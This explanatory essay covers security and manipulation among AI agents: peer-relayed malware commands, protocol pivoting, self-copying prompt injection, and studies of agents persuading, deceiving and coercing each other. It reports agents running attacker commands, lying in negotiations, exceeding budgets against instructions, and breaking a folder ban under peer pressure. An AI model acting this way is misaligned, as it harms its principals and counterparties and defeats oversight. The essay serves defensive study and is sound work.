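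The customer had no permission to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. The compiler used the operators' authority to write statistics and was supposed to use the customer's to write debugging output, but it had no way to specify which authority applied to which file. A confused deputy is a program that, like this compiler, uses its authority for someone who lacks it.

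Hardy's remedy was a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. If the customer had needed to supply a token for the debugging file, he could not have supplied the billing file's token instead, because he would not have had it.

The payment agent is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. Only the payment agent can move money, but the sales agent chose where the money went. Hardy's remedy also applies here. If the payment agent paid only into accounts for which finance had issued a token, a new account number in a message would have no effect. Narrowing the authority passed on at each delegation extends this idea to longer chains.

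Natural language makes the deputy harder to protect. The dangerous file name could enter Hardy's compiler at only one place, which an engineer could fix, but an agent may treat any sentence it reads as a request, including a remark at the bottom of an invoice. A single test could also have exposed the compiler's mistake, because the compiler would have made it every time. A model may refuse a request in one wording and grant it in another, or grant it on the third attempt, so testing can only estimate how often it grants such requests. An agent can also restate the request and send it to another deputy, whose records will then attribute it to the wrong author.

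Unlike the compiler, a language model agent might notice that saving debugging output over the billing records is odd, but only if that detail is still in the request when it reaches the agent.

### A harmful command by three routes

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that refuses a harmful command will run it when another agent passes it on. They gave agents command-line access to a test machine and tried to make them install malware that would give an attacker control of it. The 18 models tested, in versions dating from November 2024 to July 2025, included GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Sonnet, several Gemini and Mistral models, and open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

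The command reached the agents by three routes. In the direct test, a malicious user sent it to the agent. In the document test, an innocent user asked a question, and the agent looked up the answer in a document that contained the command as hidden text. In the peer test, a question-answering agent read the same kind of document but had no access to the command line, so it passed the command to a second agent that could run it.

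The researchers combined three versions of the command with two manipulative messages to make six prompts, and ran each prompt up to three times. They called a model vulnerable to a route if at least one run succeeded. By that measure, 94.4% of the models were vulnerable to a direct request, 83.3% to a poisoned document and 100% to a peer. Llama 4 resisted the first two routes in every run but ran the command for a peer. An earlier version of the paper gave lower rates, so older summaries do not match these figures.

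One success in as many as 18 runs was enough to count against a model, so the 100% does not mean that the agents obeyed every harmful command from a peer. The prompt-by-prompt results are more informative because they cover all 108 combinations of model and prompt.

| Route | Models that ran the command at least once | Combinations of model and prompt that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request from a user | 17 of 18 | 80 of 108 (74%) |
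| Poisoned document | 15 of 18 | 63 of 108 (58%) |
| Request from a peer agent | 18 of 18 | 88 of 108 (81%) |

The peer route still did best, but its lead over a direct request was modest and came from a few careful models. Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 together ran the command for 6 of 24 prompts from a user and 18 of 24 sent through a peer. The other fourteen models ran it for 74 of 84 prompts from a user and 70 of 84 sent through a peer, so an attacker would have gained nothing by using a peer with those models. Choosing models for their low scores on one route exaggerates the contrast a little, but hardly enough to explain a threefold rise.

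Most of these models would run malware at almost anyone's request, which is a problem whether or not they are part of a chain. Attacks through a peer agent matter to a company that has paid for a more careful model and expects it to refuse. The results are from mid-2025 and don't show how often models released since then would refuse a peer.

### Sender, training or test design?

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply different rules to agents than to people, and suggest that safety training has mostly covered messages from people. They argue that trust between agents is the only explanation because their agents had the same internal structure in every test. But the peer test also changed the wording of the request and the receiving agent's job.

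In the direct test, the text around the command demanded immediate action and told the agent not to ask for confirmation. In the peer test, the command-running agent received only the command. The surrounding text was meant to push models into complying, but it may also have warned the careful ones. The four careful models refused 18 direct prompts in total and identified all 18 as malicious. If another agent removes the manipulative text before passing on the command, a model that refuses because it recognises manipulation has fewer signs of it to detect.

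The agents' jobs also differed. According to its standing instructions, the command-running agent's only purpose was to carry out specific operations that other agents requested. The agent in the direct test was a technical assistant, with instructions that described what users' requests might contain. A model may therefore run the command because its job is to run commands, whoever sends them. A cleaner test would give an agent the same instructions and the same bare command each time, and change only whether the sender was a user or another agent. The three tests don't include that comparison.

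A smaller experiment in the same paper is evidence against a general trust in peers. The researchers gave GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash a tool meant only to check whether another computer responds, then sent the harmful command along with the computer's address. All three models ran the command when it came from a user or a document. None did when it came from a peer, because the agent took only the address it needed. If models simply trusted peers more than users, the attack should have worked at least as well through a peer. The researchers attributed the failure to the missing manipulation. When they switched to a more flexible tool that could also launch other programs, the attack through a peer worked on all three models again.

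It remains plausible that developers trained the careful models to refuse harmful requests from people but not from agents, which would explain the jump from 6 prompts to 18. Missing warning signs would also explain it, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. To test the training explanation directly, researchers would have to train copies of one model with and without examples of harmful requests from peers, then compare them. Buyl and colleagues found a comparatively weak effect when they told a model only that its partner was another AI, which is indirect evidence that the label "agent" does not have an especially strong effect by itself.

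The results therefore suggest that passing a request through another agent can remove the signs that would have made a careful model refuse it. They support this better than the claim that agents trust peers more than users, which is too broad. The narrower problem is just as bad for the manufacturer, because its payment agent receives what looks like an ordinary task, although the request began as a stranger's message to the purchasing agent.

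### Protocol pivoting

A chain may also cross from one protocol to another. An attacker can then get in through one protocol and exploit the trust between protocols to reach something that only another protocol gives access to. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, named this attack in a May 2026 preprint, *Protocol Pivoting*. According to the preprint, the attack is possible because designers built MCP, A2A and similar standards separately, each with a security model that assumes the protocol operates alone.

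*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a June draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, sets out the steps. They begin with an instruction hidden in something an agent reads. The agent uses an MCP tool on an internal service, then delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which inherits the trust that others place in the first. The second agent then negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity. In the pump example, text from one supplier could lead the manufacturer's agents to bargain in its name with another company. Anyone can submit such a draft, and this one is a work in progress that will expire on 3 December 2026.

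The real-world evidence concerns a narrower fault called server-side request forgery. An MCP server with this fault fetches whatever web address an agent gives it, without checking where the address leads. Whoever steers the agent can make the server contact machines inside the company that outsiders can't reach. The server is a confused deputy much like Hardy's compiler, except that it is given a web address instead of a file name.

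Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that five organisations have repaired faults of this kind that Mohiuddin brought to them: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's interministerial digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Google's flaw, rated 8.0 out of 10 for severity, was in a toolkit that connects agents to databases. The toolkit followed redirects without checking whether they led to an internal machine. Google added lists of allowed and blocked addresses, and a guard against domain names that point to a harmless address during the check and a different one afterwards.

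JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching documents. One checked addresses against an approved list, but the other fetched anything the caller asked for. Mohiuddin rates that fault as medium severity and says the bank has fixed it. Weaviate now accepts only Google's own addresses in the affected settings. He also says five US federal servers, including one for veterans' claims, still have open findings. Another fault, at the security company Rapid7, scored only 2.7. Rapid7 fixed it in September, according to *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, an article on a French developer site.

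Mohiuddin had predicted in May that teams with no shared code or owner would all make this mistake, and he regards the repairs as confirmation. The repairs show that competent, unrelated teams can make it, but we would also need to know how many servers he examined and found sound to estimate how common it is.

The repairs are much weaker evidence for the full chain. The French article describes malicious instructions passing from agent to agent at each organisation it lists. But the faults that Stanciuc describes lie in how a single server fetches addresses, and an attacker could exploit them through one agent. The severity scores likewise rate a fault in one piece of software. Mohiuddin's draft lists movement across protocols as an area for further analysis. Pivoting is a plausible way to reach these servers, and the repairs confirm that some of them would have carried out requests from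 anyone who reached them.

iXBT's *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* reports that Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec, who has also studied attacks on MCP, considers protocol pivoting essentially a form of prompt injection. He is right about how the attack begins, since every step in Mohiuddin's draft depends on an agent having obeyed injected text. The new name is still useful if it draws engineers' attention to the handover between protocols. A company that monitors traffic into each protocol separately may miss a task that leaves through MCP and returns through A2A. Google's repair limits where the server can connect even after an attacker has fooled the agent, so it helps whichever view is right.

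### Instructions that copy themselves

Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari demonstrated a more ambitious attack in *Prompt Infection* (2024). They injected text instructing an agent to do something harmful and to copy the text into its output. The next agent to read that output received the same instructions and could pass them on, much as a computer virus spreads. Lupinacci and colleagues, reviewing this work, note that the attack could lead to data theft and fraud, and that more capable models carried it out more effectively. Lee and Tiwari also tried labelling messages that came from agents, but this defence was insufficient by itself.

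Whether such an instruction spreads depends on how many agents each agent writes to and how likely each recipient is to adopt it. Suppose, for illustration, that every infected agent sends its output to four others, each of which has a 20% chance of adopting the instruction. Each infected agent then infects 0.8 others on average, and the outbreak dies away. At 30% the average is 1.2, and the outbreak can grow until it runs out of new agents. If each agent writes only to the next one in a line, the instruction can't multiply. Even if each agent had an 80% chance of passing it on, it would survive five handovers only about a third of the time.

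Later attacks don't need agents to copy the attacker's message. In the peer test, the question-answering agent dropped the manipulative message and passed on only the command, which still did damage. A relay that trims messages this way would probably drop a copying instruction as well. An attacker who wants money from the pump manufacturer has to get through both the purchasing agent and the payment agent, and a request that sounds like routine business will survive a rewrite better than an instruction to repeat itself word for word.

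### Three checks that amount to one

A company might have several agents check the same request. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three agents each miss 10% of bad requests and that their misses are independent. All three then miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of bad requests. Now suppose that the last two agents skip the check because the sender is internal. Then 10% of bad requests get through, a hundred times as many, even though the chain still has three agents.

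The difference is larger in practice when an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, seven independent attempts will more likely than not include a success. At 0.1%, the attacker needs about 700 attempts, and somebody may well notice before then.

Skipping the later checks can look reasonable to an agent or engineer who reviews the record. If one request in 1,000 is bad and the first agent stops 90% of those, the next agent sees a bad request only about once in 10,000 tasks, so its check almost never catches anything. This is because the first agent has already stopped most of the bad requests. The company could not learn from this record that an attacker had found a way past the first agent.

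Even if all three agents do check, their errors won't be independent when they run on the same model, because they share the same training. A request that looks harmless to one is likely to look harmless to the others. Randomness in the model's output and different standing instructions make the copies differ somewhat, but asking the model again won't help much if it regularly fails to recognise a whole type of request as harmful.

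Suppose that 5% of bad requests fall into a blind spot that all three agents share. Each agent also misses about 5.3% of the remaining bad requests, independently of the others, so its total miss rate is still 10%. Now about 5% of bad requests pass all three agents, fifty times the 0.1% expected if all their misses were independent. A company that tested each agent separately would measure the same 10% in both cases. To detect the shared blind spot, it would have to give all three agents the same bad requests and count how many get past all of them.

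Using models from different developers should help, but they can share weaknesses. In the peer test by Lupinacci and colleagues, one of the six prompts worked on all 18 models, while another worked on only nine. An attacker can reuse the prompt that works on every model, so an average over many prompts understates the risk. The payment agent adds a more dependable check when it consults evidence the attacker didn't write, such as the supplier's bank details that finance already has on file.

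## How one agent persuades, deceives or coerces another

A manufacturer's purchasing agent can know who sent a message and still respond to it badly. A supplier's sales agent, writing under its own name, can argue for a larger order, lie about the supplier's stock, or threaten the manufacturer with consequences for refusing.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo et al., 2026) defines persuasion, deception and coercion as three ways for one agent to deliberately steer another's behaviour. An agent persuades by offering information, arguments or a framing, and it succeeds when the target comes to prefer the requested action. It deceives by introducing something false, so that the target bases its decision on wrong facts. It coerces by threatening and imposing penalties that the target can avoid by complying.

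An agent can be coerced even if it can't suffer, because a counterparty may be able to damage its task, tools or performance record. Smith and colleagues say coercion requires this ability to do damage, a point they take from Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), a study of military threats, which held that coercion depends on the power to hurt.

The scheme does not cover prompt injection. It also excludes jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own safety rules) because other researchers have studied it heavily.

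### One sales agent, four methods

Suppose the sales agent wants an order for 5,000 bearings today.

| What the sales agent does | Method | What changes for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfully says that a discount ends tonight | Persuasion | It has a real reason to order today |
| Says so although the discount runs all month | Deception | It believes in a deadline that doesn't exist |
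| Threatens to post a bad rating of the manufacturer unless the order arrives tonight | Coercion | Waiting now has a cost |
| Hides a command to buy in a price list | Prompt injection | It treats the supplier's text as an instruction it must follow |

Prompt injection differs from the other three methods because it fails if the purchasing agent knows the supplier wrote every word and treats those words only as a supplier's statements. The agent then has no reason to obey the hidden command, because a supplier has no right to give the manufacturer's agent orders. The true deadline would still be a reason to hurry, the bad rating would still be harmful, and the false deadline would still mislead the agent unless it checked. A developer who solved prompt injection completely would therefore not have stopped the other three methods.

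One message can combine methods. A sales agent that threatens a bad rating without having access to the rating system is using a lie to coerce. There is also no sharp line between threats and ordinary bargaining. If the sales agent warns that it will sell the stock to somebody else, the manufacturer would lose only an offer it had no right to, whereas a bad rating would leave it worse off than if it had never contacted the supplier.

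A true but misleading selection of facts is harder to classify as persuasion or deception. Suppose a sales agent truthfully tells a purchasing agent that a discount ends tonight, but doesn't mention that a new price list with even lower prices takes effect tomorrow. The purchasing agent now wrongly believes that waiting will cost more.

In the experiments by Smith and colleagues, this message would count as persuasion. Their graders are language models that mark a statement as false only if the scenario's documents contradict it, and they do not mark omission or emphasis. But it is better to call the message deception because, like a lie, it works by giving the purchasing agent a false belief that the agent then acts on. If the sales agent had said nothing about either price, the purchasing agent would only have been uninformed.

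In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) rate honesty on a scale from 0 for outright lies to 4 for being fully helpful even against one's own interest. Misleading but technically true statements score 1, and withholding information without lying scores 2.

### Two ways to measure influence

Smith and colleagues paired an influencer agent with a target agent in five settings, the first four of which produced more than 52,000 usable conversations. In each treated run, they gave the influencer a goal and told it to use persuasion, deception or coercion. In baseline runs, they gave it no such instruction. The targets in those four settings were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 mini. The influencers included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6. For coercion, the influencer also had tools that could impose real penalties within the scenario.

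The researchers calculated two effects. The effect of the instruction is, in its simplest form, a subtraction:

average result with the instruction − average result without it

It uses every run, including those in which the influencer refused. The effect of an attempt is calculated with the same subtraction, but the only treated runs included are those in which the influencer tried the assigned method and otherwise followed its instructions. The calculation also excludes baseline runs in which the influencer tried to influence the target unprompted or broke its instructions.

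A company can use the effect of the instruction to judge what happens when a supplier tells its sales agent to coerce, and the effect of an attempt to judge how dangerous a coercing agent is. The two can differ widely when agents refuse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 95% of the runs in which the researchers told it to coerce a reviewer, which brings the estimated effect of the instruction closer to zero. That estimate is still the more secure one because the researchers decided which runs received the instruction. The influencers determined which runs counted as attempts, and runs that ended in an honest attempt may differ from the others in ways that also affect the result.

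In three settings where one agent reviewed another's proposal, persuasion, deception and coercion all raised the overall approval rate, deception most and coercion least. Some of the increase may come from persistence alone, because baseline runs ended with the reviewer's first decision, while an agent using one of the three methods could keep trying after a rejection until the turns ran out.

The instructions for the persuasion runs forbade fabrication, but 57% of those runs contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% of baseline runs. The effect of an attempt is about the same size when runs with false claims are excluded, so honest argument probably works too. But if a supplier tells its sales agent only to be persuasive, the agent may still lie.

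### Two assistants arranging a meeting

The fourth setting is closer to trade because neither agent had authority over the other. Two assistants negotiated a meeting time for their users, and one slot was acceptable to both. The influencer scored 1 if it got the slot its user preferred, 0.5 for an acceptable slot, and 0 for an inconvenient slot or no meeting. In the baseline, Smith and colleagues told the influencer to negotiate fairly.

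| Instruction to the influencer | Won preferred slot | Settled for an acceptable slot | No meeting | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate fairly | 2.7% | 96.8% | 0.0% | 0.51 |
| Persuade | 36.3% | 28.7% | 34.9% | 0.51 |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 16.9% | 13.4% | 0.78 |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 1.8% | 44.7% | 0.54 |

Influencers that used persuasion got their preferred slot about thirteen times as often as those that negotiated fairly, but their users did no better on average. In all 2,062 runs that ended without a meeting, the influencer insisted on its preferred slot to the end. An influencer that never compromises scores 1 when it gets that slot and 0 when the talks fail, so it has to succeed more than 51% of the time to outscore a fair negotiator. The coercing influencers almost never compromised and succeeded 53.5% of the time, so their average score barely rose.

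Deception was the only method that clearly gave an advantage. It probably led to fewer breakdowns because a target that believes a false claim about the other user's calendar has no reason to keep pushing for a different slot. In ordinary business, a supplier will notice if its agent drives away a third of its customers and will change the instructions, but it has less reason to change them if the agent lies successfully.

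The targets differed greatly in how often they agreed to the influencer's preferred slot. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 1% of persuasion runs, 13% of coercion runs and 53% of deception runs. Gemma and GPT-5.4 mini did so in 47% and 62% of persuasion runs, respectively, and both did so in more than 70% of coercion runs and more than 80% of deception runs. In 94% of its persuasion runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered a slot acceptable to both users, but the influencer turned most of those offers down. Refusing the influencer's slot protected Claude's user from a bad time, though 62% of the persuasion runs ended with no meeting.

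The coercion results are harder to compare with the rest. The researchers did not allow a coercing influencer to concede, and they mistakenly stopped these talks after eight turns instead of twelve. All the failed coercion talks had reached that limit, and some might have produced a deal with more time, so the 44.7% breakdown rate for coercion is an upper limit.

The threats also relied on both users working in departments of the same organisation. The influencer could file a lasting negative review of the other user, visible to that user's managers, or report the other agent to the administrators who could suspend it. Agents of different companies often lack this power. A sales agent dealing with another company would need a shared marketplace or rating system to have it.

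### Two agents sharing a research project

In the fifth setting, two agents worked for the same principal on weak-to-strong generalisation, research on how a weaker model can help train a stronger one. They shared files and a forum but could not message each other directly. Each had its own research direction. In treated runs, the influencer also had a hidden goal: to make its colleague abandon its direction for another. The influencer could not punish the colleague and was instructed not to invent results.

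Smith and colleagues had another model read the colleague agent's whole record and score, from 0 to 1, how far that agent's work had moved towards the influencer's direction. They counted a score of at least 0.5 as a change of direction. The hidden goal raised the rate of such changes by 21 percentage points on average.

Results varied widely around the average. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both roles, the rise was more than 62 points. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.1 Fast also had large effects on at least two of the three targets, and Grok 4.20 had middling effects. The effects of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini were small or indistinguishable from chance. Of the 23 pairings tested, 12 showed a significant rise and none showed a significant fall. A company that tested its agent only against GPT-5.4 could conclude that the agent was safe from this kind of influence, when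 a test against Claude Sonnet 4.6 might show that it was not.

Persuasion also worked more often in longer conversations. In a pilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the influencer and GPT-5.4 mini as its colleague, the colleague changed direction in 20% of runs lasting eight turns and 64% of runs lasting sixteen. The exact gap is uncertain because the shorter test had only 15 runs. Still, testing a single exchange would have missed most of the effect, just as testing one message alone misses the effect of friendly conversation before it.

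The measured outcome, a change of plan, isn't always harmful. Researchers should sometimes drop an idea when a colleague makes a good case for another, and the directions on offer were genuine research ideas. The harm comes from the influencer's hidden goal, because it would have argued for the change whether or not it was a good idea. The agents also all served the same principal, so the results show how one peer can influence another but not how readily an agent would drop its plan for an outsider.

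Agents in any of the five settings may have recognised that they were in a test. Smith and colleagues gave them neutral job titles but did not otherwise control for this. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or worse if it decides that nobody can get hurt, so the error could go in either direction.

### What agents do in markets without being told

A business rarely instructs its sales agent to deceive anybody. It asks for a good price, and the agent chooses how to get one.

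Even honest bargaining can leave one side worse off when the agents differ in ability. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over cars, electronics and houses. On 39 deals that all the compared pairings completed, weak sellers facing the stronger DeepSeek-R1 accepted 7% to 14% less than DeepSeek-R1 did when selling to a copy of itself. Weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more. The average price was about $1.4 million, so the houses largely determine these percentages.

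Some buyers also disobeyed their principals. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, went over its budget in 11.8% of cases, and the much stronger GPT-4.1 did so in 2.2%. Several buyers with generous budgets paid more than the listed retail price. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues examined, the seller had often asked for the buyer's budget early on. The buyer revealed it, despite instructions not to do so unless necessary, and the seller then aimed its price at that figure without needing to lie or threaten.

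The models in that experiment are old, but newer ones produced a similar gap when the goods were real. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees, who each had $100 to spend. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two parallel markets run only for the study, each person had an even chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Neither difference was trivial, since the median price was $12.

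People represented by the weaker agent did not seem to notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. A principal may therefore find nothing wrong with the final terms. The participants were volunteers from the company that makes both models, and other buyers might be more suspicious.

Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices in Anthropic's market, once the researchers allowed for sellers who had asked for more to begin with. This need not conflict with the strong effects that Smith and colleagues got by changing instructions, because a lie or a threat gives the other agent new information or a new penalty to consider, and a tougher tone does not. Anthropic's employees were also trading small items with colleagues, in a market that the company did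 not intend to be adversarial.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested dishonest sellers in a simulated market built at Microsoft, where customers' agents chose among restaurants or building contractors. Some businesses put invented awards and reviews or scare stories about rivals into their descriptions, and others inserted commands, a technique called prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely responded to any of these. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, though a forceful injection had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and prompt injection often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business.

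Bansal and colleagues call the awards and reviews psychological persuasion, but the businesses had made them up, so they count as deception under Smith and colleagues' definitions. The experiment therefore shows that some models can ignore crude lies and commands in an advertisement, but it doesn't test how those models respond to a good argument or to a lie that fits the facts they already have.

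It also found that every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, a weakness that a seller can exploit without any of the four methods. Sonnet 4.5, the best at resisting manipulation, took the first offer every time in some conditions. Even GPT-4.1, in its best case, chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. This bias does no harm when the offers are equally good, but otherwise it can let a fast seller beat a slower one with a better offer.

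Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that bargaining agents mislead each other without being told to. They had five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, haggle over groceries such as rice and cooking oil. Each side had a limit beyond which it should not trade. When only one side knew both limits, a judging model scored that side's honesty between 1.01 and 1.26 on average, close to the score for "misleading but technically true".

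The dishonesty did not lead to better deals. When a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller knew both sides' limits and the buyer knew only its own, the buyer still took about 70% of the available gain. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the informed side drifted towards the less-informed side's ambitious offers. Counting misleading statements is therefore a poor way to measure the harm they do.

When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to maximise its own profit as a seller, it got much higher prices and its honesty fell by up to 0.72 points. In one version, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average. In examples from agents trained as both buyer and seller, the messages stayed bland and only the offers became extreme. A monitor that looks for pushy language would probably miss these offers.

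*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) reviews research on agent marketplaces and reports that agents repeatedly become less honest when honesty conflicts with payoff. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), agents generally took part in trade more often than people had in an earlier experiment with the same design, but their business was much more concentrated among a few sellers. This concentration could let one dishonest seller deceive more buyers.

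### Can developers train harmful persuasion away?

Smith and colleagues think developers could train models not to deceive or coerce, because both are plainly harmful. They expect harmful persuasion to be harder to prevent, since agents need persuasion for many legitimate purposes. The argument that training alone can't make a targeted agent safe is that a useful agent must respond to reasons but can't verify every claim, and harmful arguments can look just like helpful ones.

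**A useful agent must respond to reasons.** If the supplier reports cracks in a batch of bearings, the purchasing agent should change its order. An agent that ignored everything a counterparty told it could not be persuaded, but would lose most of the benefit of talking. In the market that Bansal and colleagues built, customers' agents had to ask businesses about prices and services that the search results did not show. When the search gave them the three best matches to start from, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers.

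The best reply is that an agent need not be open to reasons about everything. The manufacturer can let its purchasing agent discuss delivery dates but not bank details or spending limits. This works for decisions that never depend on what a supplier knows, but not for quantity and timing, where the supplier's information is valuable and a misleading argument can do damage. The premise still holds, but for fewer decisions than it first appears to.

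**It cannot verify every claim.** Checking takes time and money, so the useful question is when a check is worth its cost. Take the claim that a discount ends tonight, with invented numbers. If the claim is true, ordering today saves the manufacturer €300. If it is false, the manufacturer buys stock too early and loses €500. Suppose that 80% of such claims are true. Believing them all gains an average of

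0.8 × €300 − 0.2 × €500 = €140

per claim. Checking each one first gains €240 minus the cost of the check, because the agent then acts only on the true claims. A check is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than €100. In general, it pays whenever its cost is below the chance that the claim is false multiplied by the loss from believing it.

An agent can check many claims with little effort by going to the source. It can read a published price list, ask the carrier about a shipment or look up an account that finance already has on file. These include some of the claims that would lose the most money if false. But some facts can only come from the counterparty, such as whether a supplier would really refuse a lower price.

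When a purchasing agent can't check a claim in advance, a market can still make lying expensive. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, let sellers back a claim about quality with a deposit, called a warrant. After delivery, a buyer could pay a small fee to challenge the claim and receive the deposit if the claim was false. GPT-4o agents acted as both buyers and sellers. The sellers misrepresented quality when only ratings restrained them, and warrants reduced the deception.

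The incentive is easy to work out. A seller that passes off a cheap product as a good one saves the difference in production cost, *s*. If buyers challenge with probability *q* and the deposit is *E*, the lie loses money when

*qE* > *s*

With a saving of €4 and a deposit of €10, buyers would have to challenge more than 40% of the time. The method has two gaps. Sellers in Lei and colleagues' design could choose not to offer a warrant, so buyers would have to be more suspicious of unbacked claims. The method also requires that somebody can eventually establish the truth. A buyer can inspect a bearing after delivery but may never learn whether the supplier's "final" price was really final.

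**Harmful arguments can look just like helpful ones.** A true deadline and a false one can reach the purchasing agent in identical words. Training can teach the agent how often such claims are true, but not which of two identical messages is false. With the numbers above, an agent that believes every claim loses an average of €100 per claim to false ones, and getting better at reading messages won't reduce that loss. Rejecting every claim would avoid the loss but also give up the average gain of €140.

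Training agents to resist manipulation could prevent much of the damage, because most harmful messages aren't identical to helpful ones. Susceptibility also varies between language models, which supports this view. Sonnet 4.5 ignored invented awards that led weaker models to pay more, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was almost never persuaded to give up the preferred meeting slot, though it remained willing to compromise. Developers could train an agent to ask for evidence, to distrust urgency and to discount claims that benefit the speaker.

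That resistance may not extend to deception. In the same scheduling experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave way in 1% of persuasion runs but 53% of deception runs. An agent can recognise pressure from the conversation alone, but it often needs outside information to recognise a plausible lie. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that a judging model could readily identify dishonest bargaining, but they had shown it both sides' true limits, which a real buyer never sees. None of these experiments trained a target to resist influence and then measured how many good arguments it also rejected, so it remains unclear how much resistance an agent can gain before it stops being useful.

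Developers can also train the agents that do the persuading. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made threats in only 21 of about 4,460 runs where Smith and colleagues told them to coerce, which suggests that a developer can make a model reluctant to threaten. But the manufacturer doesn't choose the supplier's model, and the supplier can pick a less reluctant one or train its own to seek profit. In the grocery experiment, such training was enough to make a seller less honest.

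## Pressure from groups of agents

On a shared forum or marketplace, the manufacturer's purchasing agent may read messages from dozens of agents at once, and their agreement can persuade it when no single message would. A group can supply arguments, examples of behaviour and apparent independent confirmation. Repeating an argument doesn't improve it, so additional agents strengthen the case only if they contribute different arguments. Examples show what other agents did and often what happened to them. Real confirmation, in which agents reach the same finding separately, can be very strong evidence, but it is easy to fake.

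Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new supplier is as likely to be sound as unsound. A customer endorses a sound supplier 80% of the time and an unsound one 20% of the time, so each endorsement multiplies the odds that the supplier is sound by 0.8/0.2, or 4. After *n* endorsements from customers who judged separately, the odds are

4ⁿ to 1

Three endorsements give odds of 64 to 1, or a chance of about 98%.

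Suppose the supplier runs all three accounts. It would post the endorsements whether it was sound or not, so they don't change the odds, and the chance stays at 50%. Suppose instead that the endorsements come from three real customers' agents that run on the same model and read the same documents. The first endorsement is useful evidence, but the other two mostly repeat it, so the chance stays near 80%. Similar models can share a blind spot here, as they can when checking a payment, and a study by Anthropic warned of the same risk, according to *When AI Agents Clash*. The purchasing agent reads the same three messages in every case and can't tell from them whether the right figure is 98%, 80% or 50%.

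### Teammates who changed their minds

Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* describes an experiment at the security company Check Point that compared arguments with examples. The researchers placed one agent, built on a leading model, in a finance team and told it not to open a certain folder. The agent needed a file from that folder to finish its report, so it could obey only by saying it was blocked and asking for help. Before each step, it read a shared board with updates from ten teammates.

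The researchers wrote all the teammates' messages themselves instead of using a model, which let them repeat each condition hundreds of times and change one thing at a time. They also adjusted the scenario so that the agent would start out undecided, aiming for a violation rate of about 50%. The actual baseline was 33% in one series of runs and 44% in another.

| What the teammates did | Baseline in that series | Runs in which the agent opened the folder |
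|---|---|---|
| Insisted that the ban no longer applied | 33% | 11% |
| Argued that the benefits outweighed the cost | 33% | 9% |
| Asked the agent to return a favour | 33% | 17% |
| One teammate reversed | 33% | 48% |
| Four teammates reversed | 44% | 74% |
| Eight teammates reversed | 44% | 98% |

Every kind of direct urging made the agent more likely to obey the rule. When a teammate told it that it was choosing the worse option, the agent answered that the rule was "categorical". The teammates who reversed first agreed with the rule, then posted that they had reconsidered and opened the file. They gave no reason and did not ask the agent to do the same.

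The share of runs in which the agent obeyed the rule fell from 56% to 26% with four reversals, then to 2% with eight, so the last four had the larger proportional effect. Each reversal also removed a teammate who had sided with the rule, so Check Point's design can't separate the effect of a growing majority from that of losing allies. Laurmaa compares the result with psychologist Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people often went along with a clearly wrong majority but did so less when somebody else dissented.

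Laurmaa suggests that a reversal looks like new information, whereas pushing for a violation from the start is easy to recognise as pressure. The results fit this explanation, because violations still fell when teammates who insisted that the ban no longer applied also claimed that several of them had already read the file. Reporting that others had read it was therefore not enough by itself to increase violations.

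That may have been a sensible inference. The few times the agent explained a violation, it cited an unverified message that the restriction no longer applied. An agent that watches eight colleagues accept a ban and then ignore it has some reason to believe such a message. Its mistake would then have been failing to ask someone entitled to lift the ban, rather than copying the crowd. Rerunning the reversals on a board without that message would help to show which mistake it made.

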